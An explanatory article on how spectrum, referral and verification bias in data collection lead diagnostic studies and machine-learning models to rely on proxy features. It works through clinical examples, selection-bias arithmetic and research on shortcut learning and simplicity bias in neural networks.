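# How Data Collection Makes Models Learn Proxy Features Instead of Their Targets

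## What are spectrum, referral and verification bias, and what is a proxy feature?

The way people collect examples for a machine-learning model can make an irrelevant feature predict the right answer. Epidemiologists met the same problem decades earlier in hospital records, which cover only the people who came to hospital. *Bias in Analytic Research* (Sackett, 1979) illustrates it with household interviews of random samples of the general population. Of the 224 people with a respiratory disease, 7.6% also had a disease of the bones or organs of movement, compared with 7.2% of the 2,560 people without a respiratory disease, so having the first disease did not help predict the second. But among the 257 interviewees who had been in hospital during the previous six months, 25% of those with a respiratory disease also had a disease of the bones or organs of movement, compared with 7.6% of those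 without. People with both conditions had gone into hospital much more often (5 of 17) than everyone else (about 9%), so they were overrepresented in the hospital group. Because there were only five such people in that group, the size of the increase is uncertain, but the mechanism does not depend on it.

Suppose a developer trained a model on those hospital records to detect bone and movement disease. The model would use respiratory disease as a predictor because this would improve its score, and it would keep doing so for people outside hospital, where respiratory disease carries no information about bone and movement disease. Bone and movement disease is the target, which is what the developer wants the model to detect. Respiratory disease is a proxy feature, which is a feature other than the target that predicts the label in the training data but stops predicting it elsewhere. Machine-learning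 researchers also call this a shortcut.

Epidemiologists developed the ideas of spectrum, referral and verification bias to describe such sampling problems in studies of diagnostic tests. The definitions here are informal. Spectrum bias arises when the mix of cases and non-cases in a study differs from the mix doctors see in practice. Referral bias comes from how patients reach the dataset. Verification bias comes from the choice of which patients get a trustworthy diagnosis, and by what method.

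### Sensitivity, specificity and the appendicitis study

A study of diagnostic accuracy compares an index test, the test being evaluated, with a reference standard (often called the "gold standard"), the procedure whose result researchers treat as the truth about each patient. An index test can be anything that sorts patients into positive and negative, such as a blood measurement, a scan or a symptom. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition who test positive, and specificity is the share of patients without it who test negative. The biostatistician Jacob Yerushalmy introduced both terms in 1947, as Feinstein recounts in *On the sensitivity, specificity, and discrimination of diagnostic tests*.

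Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, use a study of appendicitis to show how misleading the two numbers can be. Pearl, Hale, Molloy and colleagues (1995), in *Pediatric appendectomy*, reviewed the charts of 1,366 children who had their appendix removed in Department of Defense hospitals over twelve months. The appendix was inflamed in 1,209 of the children and normal in 157. The counts below use pain in the right lower abdomen as the index test and the surgical finding as the reference standard. They are approximate because they are calculated from rounded percentages.

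| | Inflamed appendix | Normal appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the right lower abdomen | 1,161 | 149 |
| No such pain | 48 | 8 |
| Total | 1,209 | 157 |

Sensitivity is 1,161 / 1,209, or 96%. Specificity is 8 / 157, or 5%. The likelihood ratio of a positive result combines them by dividing the probability of a positive test in a case by the probability in a non-case. Here it is 0.96 / 0.95, or about 1.0. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds of disease unchanged, so a classic sign of appendicitis looks useless.

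Pain on the lower right looks useless as a test because every child in the table had an operation. Surgeons seldom operate for appendicitis on a child without this pain, so children without it are almost absent from both columns. The test would have correctly cleared those missing from the right-hand column, and leaving them out lowers specificity. Those missing from the left-hand column had appendicitis that the test would not have caught, so their absence raises sensitivity. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the same hospitals had examined another 3,000 children with belly ache and sent them home, that none of them had appendicitis, and that 600 had pain on the lower right. Specificity over the whole group would be (8 + 2,400) / (157 + 3,000), or 76%, which is 71 points higher than in the table, even though the sign and the hospitals are the same.

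Kohn and colleagues conclude that the study shows a child almost has to have this pain to get an appendectomy. The 95% in the non-case column reflects how surgeons choose patients.

### Five categories of error

The appendicitis study has partial verification bias, one of five categories Kohn and colleagues use to sort errors in accuracy studies. The table lists the categories and the usual direction of error in each.

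| Category | What goes wrong | Sensitivity looks | Specificity looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation bias | The index test's own result helps decide the label | Too high | Too high |
| Partial verification bias | Patients with a positive index test are likelier to get the reference standard, and the study keeps only patients who got it | Too high | Too low |
| Differential verification bias | Positive and negative index tests lead to different reference standards, which can disagree | Too high if the disease can clear up by itself; too low if it becomes detectable only later | Same as sensitivity |
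| Imperfect reference standard bias | The reference standard itself misclassifies some patients | Too high if both tests tend to err on the same patients; too low if their errors are independent | Same as sensitivity |
| Spectrum bias | The mix of cases and non-cases differs from the mix in practice | Too high if the cases are unusually severe | Too high if the non-cases are unusually healthy |

Studies often use partial verification because it is convenient. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* (Newman and Kohn, 2020) describes a study of jaundice in newborns, in which doctors and nurses judged by eye how far down the body the yellow colour reached. To keep the work feasible, the investigators enrolled only babies who were already going to have a blood test, which staff ordered partly because a baby looked yellow. Jaundice below the nipple line had high sensitivity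 (97%) and low specificity (19%), as in the appendicitis table.

Incorporation bias is common, and it makes a study circular because the test being evaluated helps determine the diagnosis it is judged against. Newman and Kohn cite a systematic review of two blood enzymes, amylase and lipase, as tests for acute pancreatitis. A widely used definition of pancreatitis requires two of three features, one of which is a high amylase or lipase level. The test can also influence the diagnosis through a doctor's judgement. In a study of heart failure, two cardiologists diagnosed each patient from medical records that included the chest x-ray, and an enlarged heart on the x-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure. Kohn and colleagues note that this shows only that heart size weighed heavily in the cardiologists' judgement. Such a study measures how well the test predicts the diagnosis a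 doctor will record, rather than how well it predicts the disease.

Differential verification bias tends to appear when investigators try to repair partial verification. In the appendicitis study, they could include the children who went home and follow them up for a few weeks. The study would then have two reference standards, surgery and follow-up, which give different results for a mild appendicitis that would have healed by itself. If a child with mild appendicitis reports the pain, surgeons operate, find inflammation and record a correct positive. If the same child does not report it, the inflammation subsides at home and the investigators record a correct negative, so the index test is counted as correct either way. A study of elbow injuries gives an idea of the size of the effect. The index test was inability to straighten the arm, and all 647 patients who could not straighten it had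 an x-ray. Of the 311 who could, 58 had an x-ray, which showed 2 fractures (3.4%), while the other 253 had only follow-up, which found 3 problems (1.2%). Kohn and colleagues calculate that if the x-ray rate held for everyone who could straighten the arm, about six fractures were recorded as correct negatives.

When the reference standard is imperfect, its effect on a test's measured accuracy depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Kohn and colleagues think they usually do, because mild or early cases are hard for any test to detect. In their example, investigators combined several methods and found 27 genuine whooping cough infections among 212 coughing patients. Bacterial culture, the traditional reference standard, caught only 8 of the 27. A genetic test (PCR) caught 10, so its true sensitivity was 37%. Measured against culture alone, its sensitivity was 5 of 8, or 62.5%, because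 PCR more easily detected the infections that culture could also detect. The other five infections that PCR caught counted as false positives, so apparent specificity dropped a little. Real examples like this one do not always match the directions shown in the table.

Spectrum bias can affect sensitivity and specificity separately, because sensitivity depends only on the cases and specificity only on the non-cases. Among emergency patients short of breath, a test for the hormone BNP correctly ruled out acute heart failure in 76% of those who did not have it. That group included 72 people with a chronically weak heart whose breathlessness had another cause, and their BNP was high. Without them, specificity would have been about 82%. Leaving out ambiguous results also makes a test look more accurate than it is. Two studies of bedside ultrasound for blood clots in the leg, with a total of 146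 patients, reported 100% sensitivity and 95% specificity. A third study of 183 consecutive patients, which required the examiner to call every scan positive or negative, found 70% and 89%. Kohn and colleagues suspect that the first two studies had dropped the unclear scans.

Studies that recruit cases and healthy controls separately are the most prone to spectrum bias. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, cite a review of 184 accuracy studies in which this design overestimated performance about threefold compared with designs that recruited everyone together. They add that researchers still commonly use it for the first validation of deep-learning systems because it is convenient.

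*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives an example of how this can affect a clinical decision. A family doctor reads two reports on a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. The first compared infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and found 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. The second tested a general population and found 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity. One in ten of the doctor's patients with relevant symptoms has a bacterial infection. For these patients, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection according to the first report's figures, but 50% according to the second's. The doctor may well prescribe antibiotics based on the first report and hold off based on the second.

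### Where the terms come from, and what "referral bias" means

This use of the word "spectrum" goes back to Ransohoff and Feinstein's *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (1978). They argued that a test looks more accurate than it is when a study includes too narrow a range of diseased and healthy subjects, or when the people who interpret the test and the people who make the diagnosis do not work independently. They thought that attention to both points might have prevented the early enthusiasm and later disappointment over two tests, carcinoembryonic antigen (a cancer marker in the blood) and nitro-blue tetrazolium (a test for bacterial infection). In 1983, Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published what became the standard statistical treatment of verification bias, including a method to correct for it. The bias was widespread in published research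 from that period. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* lists several surveys of that research, including one that found verification bias in 31 of 33 studies of coronary artery disease and another that found it in 54% of 112 studies from major journals.

"Referral bias" has two meanings in this literature. Kohn and colleagues and the review *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (2023) give it as a synonym for partial verification bias, where the referral is the doctor's decision to send a patient for the reference standard. Sackett's 1979 catalogue of research biases includes "referral filter bias", which is a different effect. As patients move from family doctors to hospitals to specialist centres, rare causes, multiple diagnoses and hopeless cases become more concentrated. *Referral filter bias*, in the online Catalog of Bias, keeps Sackett's definition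 and gives high blood pressure as the example. Hospital patients tend to have more severe hypertension than people in the community, and it is more often caused by another disease. Its editors know of no formal evaluation of how large the effect is.

Below, "referral bias" means distortion caused by the route by which cases reach a dataset. This is the wider sense that descends from Sackett, and it is separate from the five categories of Kohn and colleagues. The two meanings can apply to the same patients, as with the children who reached surgery, but they describe different faults. A referral route can distort a sample even if every patient in it gets a perfect diagnosis. *Symptoms and selection bias* argues that diagnostic routines can also produce, and reproduce, links between symptoms and diseases that do not exist in unselected populations, and that this is almost impossible to correct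 after referral.

### Is a difference in spectrum a bias at all?

In *Spectrum bias or spectrum effect?* (2002), Sue Mulherin and William Miller objected to the term "spectrum bias". They pointed out that tests really do perform differently in different groups of patients, and that this variation is not a bias if researchers analyse the groups properly. They proposed "spectrum effect" instead. Usher-Smith and colleagues also prefer that term, because most diseases lie on a continuum and any test errs most often near the dividing line. A group with many patients near the line will therefore produce more errors, and a study that reports those errors has measured a real difference between groups.

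Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, kept both terms but defined them differently. They define a spectrum effect as any difference between groups in sensitivity or specificity. It becomes a spectrum bias when the likelihood ratios also differ, because a doctor who applies the average ratio will then misjudge the patient's chance of disease. They tested the distinction on cervical smears from 1,781 women, all of whom also had the reference standard, a direct examination followed by a biopsy if anything looked abnormal. Among women attending for routine screening, the smear was 70% sensitive and 94% specific. Among women at referral clinics, whose earlier smears had shown abnormalities, it was 93% sensitive and 60% specific. The likelihood ratio of a positive smear was 12.3 in screening and 2.3 in the clinics, so a positive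 result was much weaker evidence of disease in the clinics.

Part of that gap came from what the people reading the slides expected to see. When pathologists reread the smears without knowing each woman's history, specificity in the referral clinics rose from 60% to 77%. In these blinded readings, the setting no longer had an independent influence on the likelihood ratios once Elie and Coste adjusted for age and human papillomavirus infection.

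The objection to the word "bias" seems right but incomplete. An estimate from a referral clinic can be accurate for that clinic and become wrong only when someone applies it to a screening programme. But developers do the same thing when they train a model on one mix of cases and release it into another. "Spectrum bias" is therefore a reasonable name for the mismatch, as long as nobody takes it to imply that a test has a single true accuracy for all patients.

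### From measuring a test to building one

All of these biases are errors in measuring how well a finished test works. A badly sampled study may misreport how well pain in the right lower abdomen predicts appendicitis, but it doesn't make the pain a worse sign. A reader who knows the direction of the error can often still use the published number. Kohn and colleagues give the example of x-rays for detecting a blocked brain shunt. Neurosurgeons had used the x-rays in reaching the diagnosis, which should have made the test look too good, but the measured sensitivity was still poor. The reader can safely conclude that a normal x-ray does not rule out a blockage.

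A model builds its test from the sample, so whatever distorted the sample also distorts the test. A model trained to predict an inflamed appendix from the 1,366 operated children would give almost no weight to pain on the lower right, which has a likelihood ratio of about 1.0 in that sample. It would give some weight to a white blood cell count above 10,000, which Pearl and colleagues found in 91% of the children with an inflamed appendix and 62% of those with a normal one, a ratio of about 1.5. If an emergency department used this model on all children with belly ache, the model would ignore the sign that surgeons had used to pick its training cases. Sackett's hospital patients show the opposite fault, where collection adds a signal that does not exist outside the sample. A developer who tested the model on records set aside from the sample would find neither fault, because those records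 were selected the same way.

Newman and Kohn come close to this point in their appraisal of a contest to find breast cancer in images of lymph nodes. The organisers randomly split 399 slides into 270 for training and 129 for testing. The best program ranked a cancerous slide above a healthy one 99.4% of the time. But the reference standard for some slides was a pathologist's judgement, and Newman and Kohn remark that if it contained errors, the programs would be expected to share them, since the training slides had the same errors. Training would have produced this correlation, whereas in the scheme for finished tests, errors correlate because the same patients happen to be difficult to diagnose with both methods.

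Checklists for judging medical studies have begun to separate the two problems. QUADAS-3, the February 2026 revision of a checklist for accuracy studies, rates the risk of bias in each estimate of accuracy. PROBAST+AI, a checklist for prediction models, has one part on how developers built the model and another on bias in its reported performance. The 2026 review *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence for Parkinson's Disease Detection* applied both parts to programs that look for the disease in handwriting and drawings.

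Developers train general-purpose AI models in several stages, each with its own collected sample. In pretraining, they train a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web. The text itself supplies the labels, so nobody has to write them. In preference training, people or other models choose the better of two answers, and developers fit a reward model to those choices so that it can score new answers. They then train the main model to produce answers that score well. In reinforcement learning with automatic checks, the model in training, called the policy, attempts tasks such as math problems or programming jobs, and a checker, which may be a program or another model, decides whether each answer earns reward.

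In model training, an answer key or a suite of software tests determines whether an answer is correct, as surgery determined whether a child had appendicitis in the appendicitis study. Somebody has also chosen the web pages, the pairs of answers and the tasks, much as surgeons chose the children. This parallel is an inference from how the training works. Kohn and colleagues wrote about fixed tests and do not draw it, and it may hold for only some of their categories.

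## How does collecting data turn an irrelevant feature into a predictor, and why do models use it?

Data collection can make an irrelevant feature predict the label by leaving marks on the cases, mislabeling some of them, or including some more readily than others. All three can be illustrated with an invented hospital that has 10,000 patients, 10% of whom are ill. Technicians scan 20% of the patients on a portable machine and the rest on a fixed one. They choose the machine without regard to illness, so 10% of each group is ill and the type of machine carries no information about the illness. The two machines produce slightly different images. A developer wants a model that detects the illness from a scan.

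The portable machine's style is a collection artefact, a visible mark left by the way someone obtained the example. Suppose the technicians started taking the portable machine to 60% of ill patients, who are often too weak to walk, and to 20% of healthy ones. Of the 2,400 portable scans, 600 (25%) would come from ill patients, compared with 400 of the 7,600 fixed scans (5%). The style would then predict illness even if the developer collected every scan in the hospital, but it would not do so in a hospital where technicians had other habits.

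Wrong labels can have the same effect. Suppose the choice of machine is again unrelated to illness, but portable images are blurry, and the doctor labeling them marks one in ten healthy patients as ill. That adds 180 false cases to the 200 real ones, so 19% of portable scans are labeled ill, compared with 10% of fixed scans. A model that gave extra weight to the portable style would reproduce the doctor's mistakes and score better on these labels.

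*Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) makes finer distinctions. Its "population shift" (a change in patients' ages, habits or genetics) and "prevalence shift" (a change in the balance of cases and controls) both concern which cases enter the dataset. "Acquisition shift" covers scanners, resolution and protocols, and "annotation shift" covers labelling policy and the labellers' experience. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes correlations that sampling creates from correlations that already exist in the world. If only the photographs of waterbirds in a dataset carry a photographer's signature, sampling has created the link between signature and bird, and more careful data collection would remove it. But waterbirds spend more time near water, so even a perfectly representative set of photographs would link them to watery backgrounds.

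### How selection changes the odds

Suppose the technicians again choose machines at random and the labels are correct, but the hospital archives only some of its scans. Staff keep nearly every portable scan of an ill patient, because those patients need follow-up, and throw away most portable scans of healthy patients, because the images are poor. They are less selective about scans from the fixed machine.

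| | Patients | Share archived | Scans in the archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, portable | 200 | 0.9 | 180 |
| Ill, fixed | 800 | 0.5 | 400 |
| Healthy, portable | 1,800 | 0.1 | 180 |
| Healthy, fixed | 7,200 | 0.25 | 1,800 |

Half of the 360 portable scans in the archive come from ill patients, compared with 18% of the 2,200 fixed scans. Among all 10,000 patients, the figure is 10% for both machines.

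Bayes' rule gives the general relationship. Write x for everything the model can see about a patient. Among collected patients with inputs x, the probability of illness is

P(ill | x, collected) = P(collected | ill, x) × P(ill | x) / P(collected | x)

The same equation holds with "healthy" in place of "ill". Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(collected | x) and leaves the odds of illness, meaning the probability of illness divided by the probability of health:

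odds of illness in the archive = odds in the population × P(collected | ill, x) / P(collected | healthy, x)

In the hospital, the population odds of illness are 1 to 9 for both machines. For portable scans, the ratio of collection rates is 0.9 / 0.1, or 9, which raises the odds to 1 to 1. For fixed scans, the ratio is 0.5 / 0.25, or 2, which raises the odds to 2 to 9, a probability of 18%. The odds of illness are 4.5 times as high for a portable scan as for a fixed one. Epidemiologists reverse this arithmetic to correct for selection bias. *Quantifying selection bias due to unobserved patients in pharmacoepidemiologic studies* computes a "selection bias odds ratio" from the four collection rates, here (0.9 × 0.25) / (0.5 × 0.1) = 4.5, and divides the observed odds ratio by it, which gives the correct value of 1 for the hospital.

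*Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) extends the formula to any number of classes, assuming that every case has some chance of being selected. Without that assumption, the truth may be impossible to recover from the archive. For example, if staff never filed portable scans of healthy patients, every portable scan in the archive would show illness.

The effect of selection on a model depends on what determines the collection rates. Zadrozny's *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* brought the problem into machine learning from econometrics. *Correcting Classifiers for Sample Selection Bias in Two-Phase Case-Control Studies* (Krautenbacher, Theis and Fuchs, 2017) builds on that work to distinguish selection that depends on the features, on the label, or on both.

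**Selection based only on inputs the model sees** does not change the correct rule. If staff filed 90% of portable scans and 10% of fixed ones, whatever the diagnosis, the ratio in the formula would be 1 for each machine. The archive would hold far too many portable scans, but 10% of patients would be ill in both groups. The model may still perform worse in practice, because it has few fixed scans to learn from, and a model too simple to express the correct rule will fit best where the data are dense. Krautenbacher and colleagues note that Zadrozny's proof that developers can ignore this kind of selection covers only certain types of classifier.

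**Selection on the label alone.** Studies of rare diseases often include every ill patient but only a fraction of the healthy ones. If the archive held all 1,000 ill patients and one in nine of the healthy, 50% of patients would be ill in both groups. Ill patients would be nine times as likely to be included as healthy ones, whichever machine was used, so the model would overestimate everyone's risk but give no weight to the machine. Logistic regression adds a weight for each feature to a constant. Given a large sample and a correctly specified model, this kind of selection changes only the constant, and subtracting ln 9, about 2.2, would correct it. *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) derives the best prediction rule for such samples by treating the mix of labels as a result of how the sample was selected, not of how common the disease is.

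**Selection on label and feature together.** In the original archive the ratio is 9 for one machine and 2 for the other, so no single correction to the base rate can work for both. A logistic regression would give the portable machine a weight of ln 4.5, about 1.5, where the correct weight is zero. Some researchers select this way on purpose in two-phase case-control studies, oversampling both a rare disease and a rare exposure to get enough people with both. They know the selection rates, so they can count each record in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. A developer who downloads somebody else's archive usually doesn't know the rates.

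Selecting data on both the feature and the target does not always create a false predictor. Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020) point out in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* that two causes of selection stay unrelated in the sample if their effects on the chance of selection multiply exactly. In the hospital, the archiving rate for fixed scans is 0.5 for ill patients and half that, 0.25, for healthy ones. If the rate for portable scans also halved, from 0.2 for ill patients to 0.1 for healthy ones, 18% of the archived patients in each group would be ill. The actual rate for ill patients with portable scans is 0.9, well above 0.2, so a portable scan predicts illness. If that rate were 0.1, 10% of archived patients with portable scans would be ill, compared with 18% of those with fixed scans, and a portable scan would predict health.

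**Selection on something unseen.** A model can learn a misleading link between illness and machine even if staff ignore both when choosing which scans to archive. Suppose half the patients have a cough and, independently, half arrive at night. Of those with a cough, 18% are ill, compared with 2% of the others. Technicians use the portable machine for 36% of night arrivals and 4% of day arrivals. Across all 10,000 patients, illness and machine are unrelated, with 10% ill in each group. Suppose the archive then excludes patients who came by day without a cough. Among the archived patients, 10.4% of those scanned on the portable machine are ill, compared with 13.4% of those scanned on the fixed one, so the portable machine looks mildly protective. Epidemiologists call this M-bias, after the shape of the diagram that shows it. The bias disappears if the model's inputs include whether each patient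 had a cough, because 18% of archived patients with a cough and 2% of those without are ill, whichever machine the technicians used. A developer can therefore make this kind of selection harmless by recording more of the reasons for it.

### Colliders and Berkson's paradox

A collider is a variable with two or more causes. In the hospital, presence in the archive is a collider, because illness and the machine both affect whether staff keep a scan. Selecting on a collider usually makes its causes correlated in the sample, even if they are unrelated outside it. Staff rarely keep a healthy patient's portable scan, so a portable scan in the archive has a good chance of coming from someone ill. This effect is also called Berkson's paradox, after Berkson's 1946 paper *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*. For example, respiratory disease seemed to predict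 bone and movement disease among Sackett's hospital patients.

The correlation can arise without a causal process. In a purely mathematical example, the philosopher Huw Price compares the binary digits of π and e place by place, assuming they are unrelated (*Bell Correlations and Selection Bias*, 2026). If we discard every place where both digits are 1, then in the remaining places a 1 in either number guarantees a 0 in the other. Any filter that depends on a combination of properties can create a correlation between them in the same way.

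Price also stresses that selection can hide a real correlation. The appendicitis study in the previous section is an example, and the selection formula shows how strong the effect could be. With the invented figures for the children sent home, the odds of an inflamed appendix were about 78 times as high in children with pain on the lower right as in those without it. All the children with appendicitis had surgery, as did about 20% of the healthy children with the pain, but only 0.3% of the healthy children without it. As a result, among the children who had surgery, the odds were only 1.3 times as high in those with the pain.

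Griffith and colleagues describe such an effect from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when Britain tested mainly health workers and people ill enough to need hospital. In a simplified version of that policy, health workers are tested however mild their symptoms, and everyone else is tested only if their symptoms are severe. Health work then looks protective among the people tested, even if heavier exposure makes health workers sicker than average. They also describe a study of a symptom-tracking app, in which people taking ACE inhibitors, a class of blood-pressure drugs, were twice as likely to report COVID-19. Among users who had been tested, the drugs seemed mildly protective. The app's researchers calculated that non-random participation was enough to explain the association.

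Selection is often too weak to matter much, though. *Sensitivity analysis of selection bias* studied the association between smoking and having had an internal bowel examination. The odds ratio was 0.76 among people who let researchers link their answers to insurance records, compared with 0.69 in the full data. The association would have reversed only if smokers and people who had been examined both had odds of participating no more than about a third of other people's. Selection has a large effect in the portable-scanner archive because collection rates there differ by a factor of nine.

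### When the proxy is the best rule for the archive

A model that uses the portable style to predict illness in this archive has trained correctly, because the correlation is real there. Griffith and colleagues note that such correlations can improve predictions if selection works the same way where people use the model. A model that predicts COVID-19 test results in London should do well in north-east England if the same factors decide who gets tested, but it will underperform at predicting infection among untested people.

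For the same reason, using the proxy raises a model's score on held-out archive scans. A model that used only the machine would rank a random ill patient above a random healthy one 61% of the time in the archive, counting ties as half, but only 50% of the time, which is chance, among all the hospital's patients.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) demonstrates the problem with a toy dataset of stars and moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network easily classified new images with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned the locations. A rule based on shape would have fitted the training images equally well, as would one that counted white pixels, since the moons were smaller,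 so nothing in the data identified shape as the target. The paper defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data drawn in the same way as the training data but fails on data drawn differently.

The scan often contains imperfect evidence of the target. Suppose a shadow appears on the scans of 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, whichever machine took the image, and does not affect whether a scan is archived. Across the whole hospital, a patient with a shadow has a 47% chance of being ill. In the archive, a patient with a shadow has an 89% chance of being ill if the scan is portable and a 64% chance if it is fixed. A perfectly trained model would learn both archive figures, because the machine adds information that the shadow lacks. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature as one that adds information about the answer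 beyond what the core feature provides during training, but adds none during deployment.

If the shadow appeared in every ill patient and no healthy one, a model could ignore the machine without losing accuracy, so the 2026 definition would no longer count the machine as spurious. Yet networks rely on proxies in this situation too. The selection formula cannot explain this, so the explanation has to come from how networks learn.

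### Why networks rely on proxies when the target is visible

One explanation is that training favours simple rules. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces needed in a boundary that separates the classes as well as that feature allows. A "linear" feature needs one cut, because all the positive examples lie on one side. A "5-slab" feature needs four, because positive and negative examples alternate in five bands along a line. They built datasets with one linear feature and many 5-slab features, each of which predicted the label perfectly.

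To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled one set of features among the examples and left the other alone. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the more complex 5-slab features had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. Yet networks reached 100% accuracy with the complex features once the researchers removed the linear one. Four standard image networks showed the same preference on images that joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck. They used only the digit, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when the vehicle was the only useful feature.

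In a further experiment, the simple feature predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time, while every complex feature (now with seven bands) always did. Networks of six sizes still relied on the simple feature alone and scored about 95% on new data, although a perfect score was possible. The preference for simple rules therefore lowered their accuracy even on data like their training data.

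Shah and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer behaves this way on a small version of the dataset. But their evidence comes from artificial data, and they only hypothesize that real proxies are simple features. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, observed that earlier work had relied on partly synthetic datasets because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They rigorously defined simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer and showed that such networks have it.

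But a model can use a proxy that is no simpler than the target. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) designed tasks in which a straight boundary on the target feature predicts the label perfectly, while the proxy is sometimes wrong. Their guiding example is a set of photographs in which most cows are on grass and most camels are on sand. They found two properties of such data that still lead a classifier to use the background.

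They call one a geometric skew. Many training methods tend towards the separating rule with the smallest weights. The researchers observed that the weights needed to separate the classes grow with the number of examples, probably because larger samples contain more difficult cases. A rule that ignores the background has to separate all the cows from all the camels by shape, which takes large weights. It is cheaper to let the background separate the majority and to use shape only for the few cows on sand and camels on grass. For linear classifiers, the researchers proved limits on the weight w that the proxy receives. If r is the size of the shape weights needed for the minority alone, divided by the size needed for everyone, then

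1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

When exceptions are rare, r is small. At r = 0.04, for example, w is at least 0.6. As the share of animals that are exceptions rises to half, r approaches 1 and w falls towards zero. In an experiment that added a two-valued "background colour" to handwritten digits, accuracy on data with the colours reversed fell steadily as the colour became a better predictor in training. A deep image network lost about 10% or more of its accuracy on a similar test with coloured lines.

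The other property the researchers identify, a statistical skew, comes from gradient descent, the training method that adjusts the model's weights in many small steps. At the start, all examples have about the same influence, so the first steps follow the average correlation. If the background agrees with the label 90% of the time, each agreement pushes its weight up and each exception pushes it down. The net push is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, compared with 1 for a perfect target feature of the same scale. Later steps can remove the background's weight, but they shrink as the model's errors shrink. The proxy's share of the output falls only in proportion to 1 / ln t, where t is training time, so the share after a million steps is still half of what it was after a thousand.

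To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image in a set, one with a proxy that agreed with the label and one with a proxy that disagreed. They duplicated the agreeing copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplication adds no new images and does not change the boundary with the smallest weights, but networks trained on the duplicated set relied more on the proxy, both for handwritten digits and for photographs of objects. Collecting data can therefore make a model rely more on a proxy just by repeating typical cases.

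In another of their experiments, most photographs of cats and dogs had a bluish tint and a few had a greenish one, with no relation between tint and animal. A network lost about 20% or more of its accuracy when all the test images were greenish. The researchers traced this drop to a correlation between the label and a component of the difference between two colour channels. Checking whether an obvious feature such as tint correlates with the label would not have revealed this correlation.

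In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it, which they call availability. They generated examples from two hidden features, a core feature that predicted the label correctly 90% of the time and a shortcut that was no more accurate. They made the shortcut more available by scaling up its signal. Because neither feature was perfect, even the best possible classifier would make some use of the shortcut, so the researchers measured how much more a network relied on it than that classifier would.

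When both features were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the more available one. With the signal amplified 64-fold, they relied too heavily on a shortcut that was right only 85% of the time, and deeper networks did so more. Linear models showed little of this bias. Nagarajan and colleagues found that linear classifiers do rely on proxies, but in data where a straight boundary separates the two classes perfectly. The classes overlap in the data of Hermann and colleagues, so the results are compatible. Together they suggest that more than one mechanism leads models to rely on proxies.

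Availability also mattered in images. In pictures containing a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label, a standard network relied on the larger shape's colour even when it predicted the label less reliably. Hermann and colleagues then used Waterbirds, a dataset that places land and water birds against land and water backgrounds. As they made the background a better predictor, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much faster than it would have for an ideal classifier. Accuracy recovered when they enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or removed its colour. Backgrounds may become proxies so often because they take up most of the picture.

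In their mathematical analysis, a very wide network with one hidden layer of standard (ReLU) units is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of availability and predictive strength. Predictive strength is the distance of each class's average from the midpoint, in standard deviations. It is 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time, so the network is more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature is more than about 1.24 times as available. The derivation relies on several approximations and gives the direction of the bias but not its size.

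Availability and prediction may not be fully separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured the availability of shortcuts in trained networks and found that it increased with the shortcut's correlation with the true label. On real data, then, a feature may be highly available partly because collection has made it predictive. In an experiment on Waterbirds with two shortcuts, the network learned one faster than the true label and the other more slowly, and only the faster one had higher availability than the true label. A developer who looks only for features that a network learns early could therefore overlook a proxy that it learns later.

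## What do models learn when the training cases are too clear-cut or already treated?

Spectrum bias can make a test look better than it is. Suppose a test catches 95% of severe cases of a disease and 60% of mild ones. If 90% of the cases in a study are severe, the test's measured sensitivity is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60%, or 91.5%. If only 30% are severe, the measured sensitivity falls to 70.5%.

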